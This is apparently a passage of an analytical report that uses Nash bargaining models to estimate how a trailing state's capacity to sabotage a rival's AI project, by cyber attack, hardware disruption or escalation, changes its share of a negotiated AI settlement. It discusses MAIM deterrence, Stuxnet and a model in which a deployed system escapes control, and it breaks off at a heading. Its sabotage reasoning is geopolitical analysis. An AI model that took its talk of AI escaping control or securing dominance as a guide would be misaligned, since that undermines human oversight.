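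A six-month lead settles the race only if the leading power can turn it into dominance before its rival catches up. Benchmarks don't measure how long that takes. If an analyst thinks there is an even chance that it takes less than six months, they should give a six-month lead only a 50% chance of being enough, even if the lead is certain to last. If achieving dominance takes at least two years, a six-month lead may be worth very little.

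The lag also compares only models that developers have released or made available for testing, while a contest between states would depend on unreleased models, chips, factories and armed forces too. A leader that has stayed four to 14 months ahead for three years will probably still be ahead next year, but we can't predict from a past average whether it would stay ahead in a period of much faster progress.

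The same lag in months can mean a small difference in power or an enormous one. If, for illustration, the relevant capability doubles every year, a side that is six months ahead has about 1.4 times as much of it as its rival. If it doubles every month, that side has 64 times as much. People who think a small lead compounds have the second case in mind. They expect AI to take over the research that improves AI, so that progress speeds up and the follower falls further behind in capability even while its lag in months stays the same.

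### Whether a lead becomes dominance

Katzke and Futerman quote a strong version of this view from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expects those with superintelligence to have "complete dominance over those who don't". They assume for the sake of argument that this could happen and identify two conditions it would require. Military capability must advance extremely rapidly or discontinuously, and that advance must undermine existing deterrents, above all a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

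If improvement were gradual, they argue, other states could pursue their own projects and keep rough military parity. They compare this with the Industrial Revolution, when technologies spread gradually through economies. Rivals who saw a decisive advantage coming could also interfere with the leader's project, so the calculation would include their spoiler capacity.

The measured lags give some support to the idea that followers can copy quickly. But they come from a period in which Chinese developers could rent advanced chips elsewhere in Asia and, allegedly, learn from the outputs of American models. Tom's Hardware reports that both are becoming harder to do. Followers would also have to copy faster as progress sped up. An eight-month lag leaves a follower behind by a factor of only 1.6 if capability doubles every year. If capability were doubling every month, a follower that had cut its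 lag to four months would still be behind by a factor of 16.

The case for nuclear deterrence is strong when the threat is conquest. Katzke and Futerman point out that the United States might prevail in an all-out war with China but would not risk the destruction of a major American city to do it. A leading power would have to be extremely confident in its defences to attack a nuclear state. But it might not need to attack if it could outgrow its rival by taking resources that nobody yet owns. The rival would then have to threaten nuclear war even though it had not lost anything in the ordinary sense, and that threat would be hard to believe. Nuclear forces therefore seem better at protecting what the loser already has than at stopping the winner from taking nearly everything else. In Forethought's numbers, they might leave the loser with 10 units instead of 1, which raises the trailing power's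 share at p = 0.9 from 11.5% to about 12%.

If nuclear weapons rule out a decisive advantage, p has to fall. An overall probability of 0.9 is hard to defend when winning requires a very rapid leap, a way around nuclear deterrence and a lead that lasts until both have happened. If those three conditions were independent, each would have to be about 97% likely for p to reach 0.9. The figure makes more sense as the leading power's chance in a race that someone is bound to win, as in Forethought's model.

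An analyst who doubts that either side will win should include that possibility in the no-deal outcome. Suppose there is a 50% chance that neither side gains a decisive advantage and both end up with equal resources, and that the leading power would win 90% of the remaining cases. With linear utility, the no-deal payoffs and the deal are both 70:30. With log utility, Nash's formula gives about 82:18. The trailing power gets less with log utility because it has a 45% chance of ending up with 1 unit, against 5% for its rival.

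## Calculating what spoiler capacity adds to the trailing power's share

With spoiler capacity, the no-deal outcome also depends on s, the probability that sabotage would work if the talks failed. The AI figures below are new calculations that use p = 0.9 unless another value is given.

### The share formula

Suppose that utility is linear, the whole prize is 1, and successful sabotage leaves both sides with nothing. If there is no deal, sabotage fails with probability 1 − s, and the race then ends as it would have ended anyway. The no-deal payoffs are

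Leading power: dL = (1 − s) × p

Trailing power: dT = (1 − s) × (1 − p)

The leading power's payoff is larger by (1 − s)(2p − 1). By the rule that follows from Nash's 1953 theory, the trailing power gets (1 + dT − dL)/2, which simplifies to

Trailing power's share = (1 − p) + s × (p − ½)

The first term is what the trailing power would get without spoiler capacity. Each percentage point of s adds p − ½ percentage points to its share, or 0.4 points when p is 0.9.

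*Counter-terrorism analysis using cooperative game theory* (2021) derives the general rule that the deal falls midway between the least one side will accept and the most the other will concede. Here, the trailing power will accept no less than dT, and the leading power will concede no more than 1 − dL. Without sabotage, both limits are 10%, so there is nothing to bargain over. At s = 0.5, the trailing power would accept 5% and the leading power would concede up to 55%, so the deal gives the trailing power 30%. Sabotage lowers the trailing power's limit by only 5 percentage points, because that power had little to lose, but raises the leading power's limit by 45.

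At parity, where p is ½, the formula gives spoiler capacity no value. Sabotage would then reduce both sides' payoffs by the same amount, so the difference between their no-deal payoffs would not change. *Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2017) studies "spoilers" in general, such as a small lender who obstructs the restructuring of a debt. In one of its examples, one of two players can cut both players' payoffs from 1 to 0. This threat does not affect the solution, which still gives each player 1.

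The further behind the trailing power is, the more it gains from spoiler capacity. An even chance of successful sabotage adds 5 points to its share at p = 0.6 and 24.5 points at p = 0.99, where the share rises from 1% to 25.5%. The leading power would get a worse deal if it threatened to wreck the prize, because it has the larger expected payoff to lose.

In Kalai and Kalai's *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2011), the two sides split the prize equally, and the weaker side then transfers part of its half to the stronger. Here the trailing power transfers (1 − s)(p − ½). Without spoiler capacity, that is 40 points. At s = 0.25, it is 30 points, which leaves the trailing power with 20% of the prize. Kalai and Kalai do not offer their solution as a description of how people actually bargain, and the shares here are likewise benchmarks for rational bargainers, not forecasts.

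Sabotage might also harm the trailing power directly, for example if its rival retaliated. Kohlberg and Neyman count such losses against the spoiler, and with two sides each unit of expected loss takes half a unit off its share. If an attempt at s = 0.5 eliminated the whole 5% that the trailing power could otherwise still expect, its share would fall only from 30% to 27.5%. A deal avoids these losses because the threat isn't carried out, but the trailing power pays to build the capacity whether or not there is a deal.

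### Shares with linear and log utility

The table gives the trailing power's share for several values of s. The log column uses Forethought's inputs (10,000 units for the winner and 1 for the loser). In that column, successful sabotage means denial, which returns both sides to the 10 units they hold now.

| s | No-deal payoffs as % of the prize, linear (leading, trailing) | Trailing power's share, linear utility | Trailing power's share, log utility |
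|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90, 10 | 10% | 11.5% |
| 0.1 | 81, 9 | 14% | 17% |
| 0.25 | 67.5, 7.5 | 20% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 45, 5 | 30% | 35% |
| 1 | 0, 0 | 50% | 50% |

The last row is a limiting case, and how close a real state could come to it depends on what sabotage can achieve.

The log figure for s = 0.5 comes from the following steps. Without sabotage, the no-deal utilities are 3.6 for the leading power and 0.4 for the trailing power. Ten units have a utility of 1. With an even chance that sabotage works, the no-deal utilities become

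Leading power: 0.5 × 3.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.3

Trailing power: 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7

If the trailing power's fraction of the 10,000 units is t, Nash's formula picks the value of t that maximises

(log10(10,000 × (1 − t)) − 2.3) × (log10(10,000 × t) − 0.7)

| Trailing power's share | Leading power's gain | Trailing power's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 1.65 | 2.36 | 3.89 |
| 30% | 1.55 | 2.78 | 4.29 |
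| 34.8% | 1.51 | 2.84 | 4.30 |
| 50% | 1.40 | 3.00 | 4.20 |

The product is highest at 34.8%, so the deal gives the leading power about 6,520 units and the trailing power about 3,480.

In this example, denial raises the trailing power's no-deal certainty equivalent from 2.5 units to 5, because keeping its present 10 units is much better than the likely result of the race. The leading power's falls from about 3,980 units to 200. With linear utility, by contrast, sabotage also lowers the trailing power's expected payoff.

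With linear utility, every 10 points of s add 4 points to the share. With log utility, the first 10 points add almost 6, and each 10 points between 0.5 and 1 add about 3 on average. If both states have log utility, the trailing state therefore gets the most for its effort from a fairly unreliable capacity.

### Denial and destruction

Now suppose that successful sabotage, or the war that follows it, leaves each side with 0.1 units instead of 10. The utility of 0.1 units is −1. At s = 0.5, the no-deal utilities fall to 1.3 for the leading power and −0.3 for the trailing power. The trailing power's certainty equivalent is now 0.5 units, compared with 5 under denial. Yet Nash's formula gives the trailing power about 39% of the resources instead of 35%.

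The reason is k, the slope of the frontier. With log utility, k is the leading power's holdings divided by the trailing power's, so it is about 1.9 at the 65:35 deal. Switching from denial to destruction takes one unit of expected utility from each side, which helps the trailing power because k is above 1. The richer side loses little utility when it hands over resources, so when both sides face the same extra danger, it gives up more to avoid it.

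Without threats, the log deal is 88.5:11.5 and k is about 7.7. The trailing power could therefore gain from any threat that would cause it less than 7.7 times as much harm as the leading power would suffer. If a threat would halve the leading power's certainty equivalent and cut the trailing power's to a hundredth, the harm is 0.3 orders of magnitude to the leading power and 2 to the trailing power. That is a ratio of 6.6, and the trailing power's share rises from 11.5% to 12.1%. If the same threat would cut the trailing power's certainty equivalent to a thousandth, the ratio would be 10 and its share would fall to 10.4%.

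Destruction's advantage over denial is largest at intermediate values of s. Destruction gives the trailing power 20% instead of 17% at s = 0.1, and 29% instead of 25% at s = 0.25. If sabotage were certain to work, both would give 50%, because the two sides would be in identical positions without a deal.

With linear utility, threatening destruction has no advantage over threatening denial. Going from 10 units to 0.1 means each side loses 9.9 units, and the two losses cancel. The case for threatening destruction therefore requires some reason to think that the leading power would lose less utility by giving up resources than its rival would by going without them. The leading power must also believe the threat, which is less likely when carrying it out would leave the trailing power worse off than losing the race.

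### Accident risk as a substitute for spoiler capacity

The race might also end in disaster for both sides without any sabotage. Let m be the probability of such a disaster if there is no deal, and suppose that a deal removes the risk. With linear utility, each side's no-deal payoff is then multiplied by 1 − m, which gives

Trailing power's share = [1 − (1 − s)(1 − m)(2p − 1)] / 2

At m = 0.2 and s = 0, the trailing power's share is 18%, the same as with a 20% chance of successful sabotage and no accident risk. The two probabilities are interchangeable in the formula because either event destroys the prize. Accident risk therefore raises the trailing power's share by itself, which leaves less for spoiler capacity to add. At m = 0.2, building a capacity with s = 0.5 raises the share from 18% to 34%, a gain of 16 points, compared with 20 points when there is no accident risk.

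The trailing power is in a better bargaining position if its rival thinks the race is dangerous, so it might unfortunately prefer not to help make an unregulated race safer.

The effect depends on how much the deal reduces the risk. If a deal cut the risk only from 20% to 10%, the trailing power would get about 14% of whatever survived. If the risk stayed at 20%, the trailing power would get 10%, the same share as if there were no risk.

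*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan 2026) models two states deciding when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive tasks. The first to deploy gets most or all of the prize, but both suffer if the system escapes control. Suppose, with numbers that are not Tan's, that the prize is worth 30, deployment costs 10, and there is a 20% chance of a disaster that does 100 in damage to each state. The first state to deploy expects 24 from the prize (80% of 30), minus 20 for the risk of disaster and 10 for deployment, or −6 in total. The other state gets none of the prize but bears the same risk, so it expects −20. Each would therefore rather deploy first than let the other do so, although both would be better off if neither deployed. If the disaster did 200 in damage instead, the payoffs would be −26 and −40, so deploying first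 would still be better by 14.

Tan uses the term "suicide region" for cases in which states race at an expected loss. In this example, it covers prizes worth between 12.5 and 37.5 when the loss from the disaster is 100, and between 12.5 and 62.5 when the loss is 200. A worse disaster doesn't deter either state, because the state that deploys and the state that waits suffer the same loss.

The same cancellation happens in the share formula. Suppose that m is 0.2 and that a disaster costs each side as much as the whole prize is worth, instead of leaving each with nothing. The no-deal payoffs fall from 72 and 8 to 52 and −12, but the trailing power's share is still 18%. The leading power would now concede up to 48% to avoid the race, compared with 28% before, but the trailing power would accept 20 percentage points less, so the midpoint does not change. The probability of disaster affects the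 terms because it makes the prize less likely to survive, whereas greater severity makes an agreement more valuable to both sides without favouring either.

With log utility, the severity of the disaster does affect the terms, for the same reason that destruction is a stronger threat than denial. At m = 0.2, the trailing power would get about 26% if the disaster left each side with 0.1 units, and about 29% if it left each with 0.001 units. As the amount left approaches zero, the share approaches 50% for any positive risk. That seems to be a defect of log utility, which has no lower limit, rather than a useful prediction about extinction.

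Tan also calculates the share of the prize that the second state would have to receive to remove the first state's reason to deploy too early. With the illustrative numbers and a loss of 100 from disaster, that share is 40%. It goes to whichever state comes second in a race between equals, so it is not directly comparable with a negotiated share for a state that is already behind. Still, the trailing power's share is 18% at the same level of risk, which suggests that the split two states would accept may be too unequal to stop them from racing, unless the deal restrains them in some other way.

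*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a different conclusion about severity. In its model, a frontrunner and a laggard each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, and both prefer to pause if the possible disaster is severe enough. The conclusions differ because a state that pauses in this model lowers the risk, while in Tan's model the other state will deploy anyway, so waiting gives no protection. Which model fits depends on whether the rival is already committed to deploying.

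Roussel and colleagues put the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15%. With that figure, the share formula would give the trailing power 16% if it had no spoiler capacity. They base the 15% on surveys, including one of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes. In an earlier survey they cite, the estimated risk of bad or extremely bad outcomes was 31%. They also report that median estimates for human extinction are often around 5%. Using 5% and 31% in the formula would give shares of 12% and about 22%. All these risk estimates may be too high for m, since the surveys concern the danger from advanced AI as a whole and the formula needs only the part that a deal between the two powers would remove.

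Accident risk could also strengthen the trailing power by changing p. Roussel and colleagues find conditions under which the frontrunner prefers to pause while the laggard keeps racing. Suppose that pausing would cut the leading power's chance of winning from 90% to 70%, and that only a win by the trailing power would carry the 15% risk. The no-deal payoffs would be 70 for the leading power and 25.5 for the trailing power, which would get about 28% in a deal without any spoiler capacity. A leading power cautious enough to slow down on its own therefore has a weaker bargaining position than its technical lead suggests.

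### Which assumptions drive the figures

The table compares the trailing power's share with no spoiler capacity and at s = 0.5, under different assumptions. It leaves out accident risk. The first row is the basic linear case, and each later row changes the assumptions listed.

| Assumptions | Share at s = 0 | Share at s = 0.5 | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear utility, p = 0.9, successful sabotage leaves both with nothing | 10% | 30% | 20 |
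| p = 0.7 | 30% | 40% | 10 |
| p = 0.99 | 1% | 25.5% | 24.5 |
| Sabotage prevents only a win by the leading power | 10% | 32.5% | 22.5 |
| After sabotage, the race restarts with 70:30 odds | 10% | 20% | 10 |
| Both sides have log utility, sabotage is denial | 11.5% | 35% | 23 |
| Leading power linear, trailing power log, sabotage is denial | 2% | 9% | 7 |
| Leading power log, trailing power linear, sabotage is denial | 38% | 74% | 36 |

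As in the case without threats, the share depends heavily on how the two sides' utility functions differ, and at s = 0.5 it can be anywhere from 9% to 74%. A trailing power that cares mainly about avoiding ruin gains little from its spoiler capacity against a leading power that cares about every extra unit. If those preferences are reversed, the trailing power gets most of the prize. The size of the prize matters far less. If both sides had log utility and the winner got a million units instead of 10,000, the share at s = 0.5 would still be about 35%.

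The fourth row of the table covers sabotage that blocks the rival's victory without giving up the trailing power's own 10% chance of winning. Each point of s would then add p/2 points to the trailing power's share instead of p − ½. This capacity would be valuable even at parity, where a 50% chance of successful sabotage would raise a side's share from 50% to 62.5%. Spoiler capacity is therefore worthless between equals only if sabotage hurts both sides equally.

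The formula also assumes that successful sabotage is permanent. If the leading power could rebuild and resume the race with its old 90% chance, the threat would be worth nothing apart from the harm done by the delay. If the race restarted at 70:30 odds, the threat would bring the trailing power half the benefit of the basic case, and at even odds it would bring the full benefit, even though sabotage would then destroy none of the prize. With linear utility, then, the trailing power needs only to remove its rival's lead to get the same terms as if it could destroy the whole prize.

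Finally, both sides have to know s. A leading power that thinks its rival has no spoiler capacity would refuse to concede more than 10%, whatever the true capacity. *Cooperative strategic games* (2021), the later, published version of Kohlberg and Neyman's work, extends the solution to players with private information and counts the ability to share that information selectively as part of a player's strength. For a trailing power, s = 0.5 yields a 30% share only if its rival also puts the chance of successful sabotage at about one half.

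## Estimating what sabotage, cyber attack and escalation could achieve

To estimate s, an analyst first has to define success. An attack on the leading power's AI could change the no-deal outcome in three ways.

| Effect | Change in the no-deal outcome | Means that might cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The race continues, but the leading power's odds fall from p to a lower value, q | Theft of models, cyber attack, covert sabotage |
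| Denial | Both sides stay at their present 10 units | Sabotage or conventional attack on a much larger scale |
| Destruction | Both sides end up with less than they have now | War, above all nuclear war |

With linear utility, an attack that has probability s of causing a delay gives the trailing power

Trailing power's share = (1 − p) + s × (p − q)

Denial adds s × (p − ½) instead. In the estimates of s below, a delay counts as a fraction of denial. An attack that halves the leading power's advantage, for instance by cutting its odds from 90% to 70% when denial would cut them to 50%, therefore counts as half a success.

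Stealing a model shortens the lead without damaging anything, so theft needs separate treatment. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reports that AI companies could not stop a determined state from stealing their models. It places the companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where the top level would withstand the best-resourced states. The measured lag of four to eight months already reflects whatever followers have managed to copy, so an analyst who estimates p from that lag and then adds the same theft to s counts it twice.

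### The case that sabotage would work

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argued that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence, since it could not trust the rival to use the technology peacefully or even to keep control of it. Each power would threaten to sabotage the other's project before it was finished, and the threat would deter both from trying. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes this standoff as a possible default that is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and has enough capacity to sabotage it.

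The physical argument is the most persuasive part. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. They describe security at most AI companies as remarkably lax, and think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. The leading power could fix these weaknesses only slowly, and would lose some of its lead in doing so.

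They don't expect a state to begin with its most drastic option. It could start with minor disruption and step up the pressure if the rival carried on, which would show how far the state was willing to go.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney compare sabotage of AI with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, the victim knows who launched it, and retaliation is almost certain to get through. None of this is assured with sabotage of AI. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM relies on pre-emption, so it doesn't matter whether a state could identify an attacker or retaliate after a first strike. That seems right, but it doesn't settle whether sabotage would succeed, and a state that doubts its sabotage would work may not dare to try it.

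Another objection is that a state threatened with sabotage has little reason to give in. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that halting an AI project leaves a state about as badly off as having a rival sabotage it, since the state loses the project either way. This is a good objection to a demand that the leading power stop, but a much weaker one to a demand for a share of the gains. With linear utility, p = 0.9 and s = 0.5, the leading power expects 45% of the prize if it refuses a deal and gets 70% if it agrees.

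### Which conditions for deterrence bear on s

*Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. These conditions correspond to different parts of the bargaining model.

| MIRI's condition | Where it enters the bargaining model |
|---|---|
| The rival can't do the unwanted thing without crossing a red line | Whether sabotage would come in time, and so s |
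| The deterring side can monitor the line | Whether sabotage would come in time, and so s |
| It can communicate the line clearly | Whether the leading power knows what would trigger sabotage |
| Its capability is credible | The leading power's estimate of s |
| Its will is credible | Whether the threat binds |
| The cost it threatens is greater than the rival's gain from crossing the line | How much successful sabotage would take away |
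| The rival responds to costs and benefits | Nash's assumption of rational bargainers |

MIRI thinks MAIM's main problem is the lack of clear red lines that a state could monitor, and doubts that sabotage could do more than slow a rival down. Here s is the chance that sabotage works if the trailing power carries it out, so it doesn't include that power's willingness to act, which also matters a great deal to the bargain.

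### Seeing the decisive moment

A state can count a rival's chips and data centres more easily than it can see new algorithms. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) cites DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025. DeepSeek built it with far less money and infrastructure than American companies used for their frontier models. A government that watches only the hardware might miss a breakthrough, or might mistake an ordinary expansion of computing for a bid for dominance and attack needlessly.

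Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from fully automated AI research to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave rivals time to act. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, also thinks China would probably have time to notice such a takeoff. If progress were much slower, he adds, the United States might not gain a decisive advantage. MIRI is less confident, because a leap could be faster and a state that waits until automated research is under way leaves itself almost no margin.

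This links s and p. The possibility of a very rapid leap is one of the main reasons for setting p as high as 0.9, and sabotage is also most likely to come too late if the leap is that fast. If there is a one-in-three chance that the leap takes only weeks, and sabotage always fails when it does, then s cannot exceed two-thirds, however good the trailing power's methods are.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different times in different fields. No single advance would then give the leading power dominance, so the trailing power would have less to fear, though it would also have no single moment to watch for. An analyst who accepts this view should lower p before considering s.

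### Vague red lines

When a leading power makes steady progress, it is hard to tell which step should provoke an attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this a salami-slicing problem, since the leader could advance in steps too small to justify a response. MIRI adds that general improvements in AI also improve its ability to do AI research, so it is hard to forbid one without forbidding the other.

Hendrycks and Khoja name fully automated AI research as one red line, but they argue that deterrence can work without a precise one. The United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyber attack on its infrastructure would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and they think no rival wants to find out. Similarly, Delaney argues that Russia is more careful with its aircraft near NATO territory because it doesn't know exactly what would get one shot down.

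The bargaining version of the threat avoids some of this difficulty. In Nash's model, the threat is carried out if the talks fail, which both sides can observe, so the trailing power does not have to decide whether a particular AI system is too advanced. The leading power could still stall, making small concessions to keep the talks going while its project moved ahead. The trailing power would need to set a deadline early enough to leave time for sabotage, without knowing how close its rival was to success.

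### Dispersed and protected computing

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that even a successful attack would stop a project for long. The leading power could rebuild, move its work elsewhere, spread it over many sites or put it somewhere better protected. Mazarr, who co-wrote the RAND commentary, writes that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

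Delaney answers that computing is still highly centralised, and that dispersing or protecting it would slow the leading power enough that its rival could catch up. Mazarr's count of targets also matters less if the aim is delay. A trailing power might need to reach hundreds of targets to destroy its rival's whole AI industry, but it could erase a six-month lead by setting back only the most advanced projects.

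The centralisation may not last. *Against racing to AGI* argues that better algorithms, hardware and distributed training will eventually let developers surpass today's frontier without huge data centres, so threats of sabotage could slow AI but not halt it permanently. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) urges the United States to make its AI industry more resilient. Centralisation is therefore a fairly strong reply to the dispersal objection for threats that the trailing power could carry out soon, but a weak basis for a deal that has to last for decades.

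### How long a delay would last

The best-known case of state sabotage against a strategic technology is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel. MIRI writes that the worm probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached.

We can convert that damage figure into a rough delay for an AI project. If a project lost 11% of its computing power and slowed down in proportion, 12 months of work would take about 13 and a half months. To delay the same work by six months, an attacker would have to keep a third of the computing power out of action the whole time.

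Suppose the leading power is six months ahead, and its odds rise evenly from 50% with no lead to 90% with a six-month lead. A delay of a month and a half would reduce its odds to 80%. Even if the attack were certain to cause that delay, it would count as only a quarter of a success, so s would be 0.25 and the trailing power's share would be 20%.

The comparison is loose, since AI progress may not be proportional to computing power and data centres differ from enrichment plants. But MIRI's other evidence also suggests modest delays. If an attacker corrupts a model, its developers can go back to an earlier version. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed progress without stopping it. MIRI acknowledges that this is a limited sample, and the results of such games depend partly on their designers' assumptions.

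Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. The share formula supports them, because the delay has to last only as long as the lead. They believe a state could block its rival's supply of advanced hardware for a year, which would more than erase a six-month lead. But the disruption would have to fall mainly on the leading power. If both sides relied on the same suppliers and lost the same amount of time, the lead would remain and the trailing power would gain nothing.

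### Cyber attack and the side with the better AI

AI can help an attacker find weaknesses and help a defender fix them. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon finds the net effect unclear when both sides have equally good AI. But if only one state could find every intrusion into its own systems and also disable its rival's military command systems, it might gain a large temporary advantage. Fearon does not know whether this is realistic, but if it is, the advantage would go to the leading power.

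*Against racing to AGI* reaches a similar conclusion about the AI projects themselves. A leading project might have so many AI systems finding and fixing flaws that even a well-resourced state could not break in. The paper also notes that states with strong cyber forces have carried out few very damaging cyber attacks, even in wartime.

The British and American cyber tests of 2026 suggest that followers are furthest behind on long and severe attacks, the kind that serious sabotage would require. A leading power could therefore test its defences with a better automated attacker than its rival has.

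These results don't settle the matter, because they compare models only with each other, and a state's cyber forces also have skilled people, secret tools and perhaps access gained years ago. An attacker may need only one weakness that the defender has failed to find and fix. A defender may also lose confidence in systems that are sound. Fearon points out that commanders who suspect an intrusion can't tell whether a fault is their own or the enemy's. Delaney suggests that a leading power in this position might not trust its own AI for sensitive military work, which would make a decisive advantage harder to achieve.

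Still, a cyber attack probably becomes less likely to succeed as the gap in AI widens. This changes the earlier result, which assumed a constant s, that spoiler capacity adds more to the trailing power's share the further behind it is. The table uses linear utility, and its values of s are only illustrative.

| p | s | Share without spoiler capacity | Share with it | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
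| 0.7 | 0.5 | 30% | 40% | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 10% | 22% | 12 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 1% | 5.9% | 4.9 |

Spoiler capacity now adds most when the trailing power is well behind but not hopelessly so. If a state waits until its position is desperate before preparing a cyber threat, the threat may have lost most of its value.

### Escalation and destruction

A trailing power's nuclear threat depends much less on the gap in AI. Fearon argues that advanced AI is unlikely to make a state confident that it could destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a first strike, or build a near-perfect defence against them. Either would require thousands of uncertain steps to go right without any realistic test, and the rival could respond with decoys, concealment and new ways of delivering its weapons. A trailing power with secure nuclear forces could therefore still destroy much of the prize even if it could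 no longer sabotage its rival's AI.

In Fearon's account, a crisis between nuclear powers is like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can prevail over one with stronger conventional forces. This helps a trailing power that believes its survival is at stake, but the leading power can also raise the risk. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States said in 2018 it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyber attack with nuclear weapons. The trailing power might therefore be able to delay its rival but too afraid to try.

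An attempt at denial could also end in destruction. Delaney writes that the United States might mistake a long-range conventional strike by China for a nuclear one. If both sides have log utility, destruction is the stronger threat, so this risk would slightly improve the trailing power's terms as long as its rival still believed the threat.

A large nuclear attack would very probably wreck the prize, so counting it as spoiler capacity would put s close to 1. That would badly overstate the trailing power's bargaining position, because the leading power may not believe its rival would start a nuclear war over a share of future resources. The range for s below therefore excludes nuclear attack.

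### Delaney's estimate

Delaney assigns probabilities to three premises, each conditional on the ones before it:

- China expects to be almost completely disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
- China then takes action against American AI (about 60%).
- The United States then backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying these gives about 25%, which Delaney presents as the chance that such dynamics slow AI development by at least six months.

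This estimate includes the chance that China sees the danger, the chance that it is willing to act and the chance that the United States gives way, so it is not an estimate of s. In the bargaining model, s is conditional on the trailing power having carried out its threat, and the attack can work without the leading power surrendering. If a capable state is unlikely to act, s could be much higher than 25%.

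Delaney counts the second premise as true only if the attacks delay American AI by at least six months, so his 60% covers both China's decision to act and the success of the attacks. Since the chance that China acts can't be more than 100%, the chance of success if it does act must be at least 60%. If he thought China was 80% likely to act, the implied chance of success would be 75%.

I would not put much weight on this result because the definitions don't fit together well. If the second premise already includes a six-month delay, the chance of that delay is 70% × 60%, or 42%, before the United States decides whether to back down. The actions Delaney considers also include nuclear attacks, although he expects a determined China could be somewhat effective without them.

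### A range for s

Two judgements give a rough range for what means short of nuclear attack could achieve. The first is the chance that the trailing power acts in time. A range of 50% to 80% seems reasonable, since a leap could take only weeks and governments may misread what they see. The second is how much of the leading power's advantage an attack would remove on average, counting failed attacks. Damage on the scale of Stuxnet would remove about a quarter in the example above, while a long interruption to the hardware supply could remove all of it but might fail or hurt both sides. A range of 20% to 60% covers these possibilities.

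Multiplying the low figures gives 0.1, and multiplying the high ones gives about 0.5. A value of 0.25 is a sensible starting point. With p = 0.9 and linear utility, the trailing power's share would then be 20% (range 14% to 30%). With log utility and denial, it would be 25% (range 17% to 35%).

The basis for this range is very weak because neither input comes from data on attacks against AI projects. The timing depends on forecasts of an unprecedented event, and the effect depends on one case from a different industry, a few exercises and the opinions of people who disagree about MAIM. The range also assumes that frontier projects remain concentrated and poorly protected, as Hendrycks and Khoja described them in 2025. If a project were dispersed and defended by much better AI, s could easily be below 0.1.

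## Weighing the cost once the leader responds

With p = 0.9 and linear utility, an s of 0.25 would double the trailing power's share from 10% to 20%. That figure assumes that building the capacity takes no resources and that the leading power does nothing about it. We can drop both assumptions by adding an investment stage before Nash's four stages, in which each side decides how to use its money, chips and skilled people. These choices determine p and s, and the two sides then choose threats and make demands as before. The calculations below use p = 0.9 and linear utility unless otherwise noted.

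### The budget rule

Let q now stand for 1 − p, the trailing power's own chance of winning the race. The share formula can then be written as

Trailing power's share = (1 − s) × q + s/2

Effort spent on racing raises q, and effort spent on spoiling raises s. An extra point of q adds 1 − s points to the share, because successful sabotage would cancel the race that the extra effort helped to win. An extra point of s adds ½ − q. The trailing power should therefore move a little effort from racing to spoiling if

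(½ − q) × gain in s > (1 − s) × loss in q

With q at 0.1 and no spoiler capacity yet, a point of s is worth 0.4 of a point of q, so building spoiler capacity is worthwhile only if a point of s costs less than 0.4 times as much as a point of q. The table shows how this limit changes as spoiler capacity grows. In the log column, which uses Forethought's numbers, successful sabotage counts as denial.

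| s already built | Most a point of s should cost, in points of q (linear utility) | Same limit with log utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

The limit rises with s because each investment makes the other less useful. Dividing effort between them can therefore be worse than putting it all into either one. Suppose the trailing power starts at q = 0.1 and s = 0 and has 20 units of effort, each of which raises either q by 0.01 or s by 0.03. Its share is 30% if it puts everything into racing, 34% if it puts everything into spoiling, and 29% if it puts half into each.

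The rule also tests only small changes. A state that had put all 20 units into racing would lose by moving one unit out, although it would gain by moving all 20. In practice the first points of s probably take far fewer units than later ones, which favours a mixture. Racing may also improve the trailing power's cyber forces. If each point of q also added half a point of s, the first limit in the table would fall from 0.40 to 0.33.

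Money is unlikely to be the main constraint. In Forethought's numbers, an extra 10% of the prize is 1,000 units, a hundred times what each state holds now. Any state that believed those numbers and had linear utility would pay almost anything for s = 0.25. But it cannot easily buy more time, chips or people who can do this work, and it needs all three for the race.

### Hardening

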